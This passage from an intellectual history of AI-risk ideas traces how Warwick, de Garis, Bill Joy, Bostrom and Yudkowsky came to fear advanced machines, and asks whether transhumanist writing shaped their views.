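Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis were closer to Joy in time, and both had worked on what they feared. Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would dominate people by about 2050. He could reason from his own robots, and he published before Kurzweil's and Moravec's books of the late 1990s. Moravec's *Mind Children* had been out for nine years, though, so Warwick may well have known his ideas. Warwick decided to join the machines. He had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998, and in February 2000 he appeared on the cover of *Wired* with plans to become a cyborg. Joy cites that cover in his essay as an early sign of people replacing themselves with technology.

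De Garis led a group at Utah State University that designed artificial brains. In the second version of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) predicts that the great political question of the century will be whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as people. "Cosmists" would want to build them as a kind of religious duty, "Terrans" would want to stop them, and the dispute would lead to war.

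De Garis's technical argument starts from Moore's law, as Joy's does. He calculated that by 2020 a memory chip would store one bit on a single atom, so an object the size of an apple could hold about a trillion trillion bits. Quantum computers would then process the data at enormous speed. Colleagues had accused him of forgetting that memory and speed don't add up to intelligence. He knew this, but answered that nature builds an intelligent creature from a single cell, so science could eventually copy the method, using molecular robots to study the brain. This solution is much the same as Kurzweil's and uses Drexler's tools, so de Garis's premises weren't entirely his own.

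De Garis has a better reason for fear than Joy does. The artilects would not have to hate anyone to be dangerous. People swat mosquitoes without a thought for how complicated they are, and a machine far enough above us might treat us the same way. De Garis writes that nobody could be certain it would, but that the risk is zero only if nobody builds one. He had published an article on the moral dilemmas of such machines in 1990, so his alarm did not depend on Joy or *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

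Yet de Garis kept building. He says he is terrified by the possible results and filled with "religious awe" at the prospect of creating godlike beings. He is a mainstream researcher, an enthusiast and a frightened critic at once, so neither history of the fear fits him well.

The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Person and danger | Exposure to transhumanist ideas | Did the premises need them? | Would he have got there anyway? |
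|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Wiener and Good on thinking machines | None from the organised movement | No | Yes |
| Warwick on robots | Possible | Probably not | Probably |
| De Garis on artilects | Likely by 2001 | Partly | Probably |
| Joy on robots | Yes | Yes | Probably not by 2000 |
| Joy on nanotechnology | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Joy on engineered disease | Yes | No | Probably |

Turing and Wiener are therefore much better evidence than Joy that mainstream scientists could come to fear AI without transhumanists, although Joy had far more readers in his own time.

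### Did AI safety writers learn from Joy?

Nick Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" (2002) did more than any other early work to turn the subject into an academic field. Its content suggests that Joy's essay did not inspire it, although the paper appeared two years after the essay and covers several of the same dangers.

*Endgame Philosophy* quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Joy would not have defined the danger this way. If Moravec's robots replaced the human species and spread intelligence through the galaxy, intelligent life from Earth would have survived, and might have fulfilled more of its potential than people ever could. This need not be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it was the disaster Joy was warning about.

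Bostrom also already knew Joy's sources. He had announced Moravec's paper to the Extropians in 1998 and written about superintelligence that same year, and his doctoral work dealt with the doomsday argument that Joy mentions in a note. He thanks an audience at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 for comments on his own paper. Two people who read Drexler, Moravec and Leslie are likely to produce similar lists of dangers, whether or not they read each other.

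Joy's influence is easier to see in what Bostrom rejects. Bostrom argues that nobody could perfectly enforce a ban on technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, and that with self-copying machines a single breach might be fatal. Joy had made the same point about materials and factories to explain why the technologies were so dangerous. Bostrom used it to argue against a ban, and recommended developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Drexler had made both points in 1986, so Joy may only have given Bostrom a reason to repeat them.

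Yudkowsky certainly knew about Joy, having reposted a report on the Stanford symposium. But his work on friendly AI starts from Good's self-improving machine and is about how to give it the right goals, a problem on which Joy has nothing to offer. When the Singularity Institute's summit recommended Joy's essay in 2010, it was still useful as the opposing view. McGinnis used it similarly in his article that year, accepting much of the forecast but arguing against relinquishment.

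Joy probably had more influence outside these circles. Rees discusses him in the book in which he gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century, and the compiler of *The End of the World* tells other computer scientists that they have a responsibility to learn about such threats. Neither needed to be a transhumanist to take the subject seriously, and Joy's position at Sun made it easier for people like them to do so in public.
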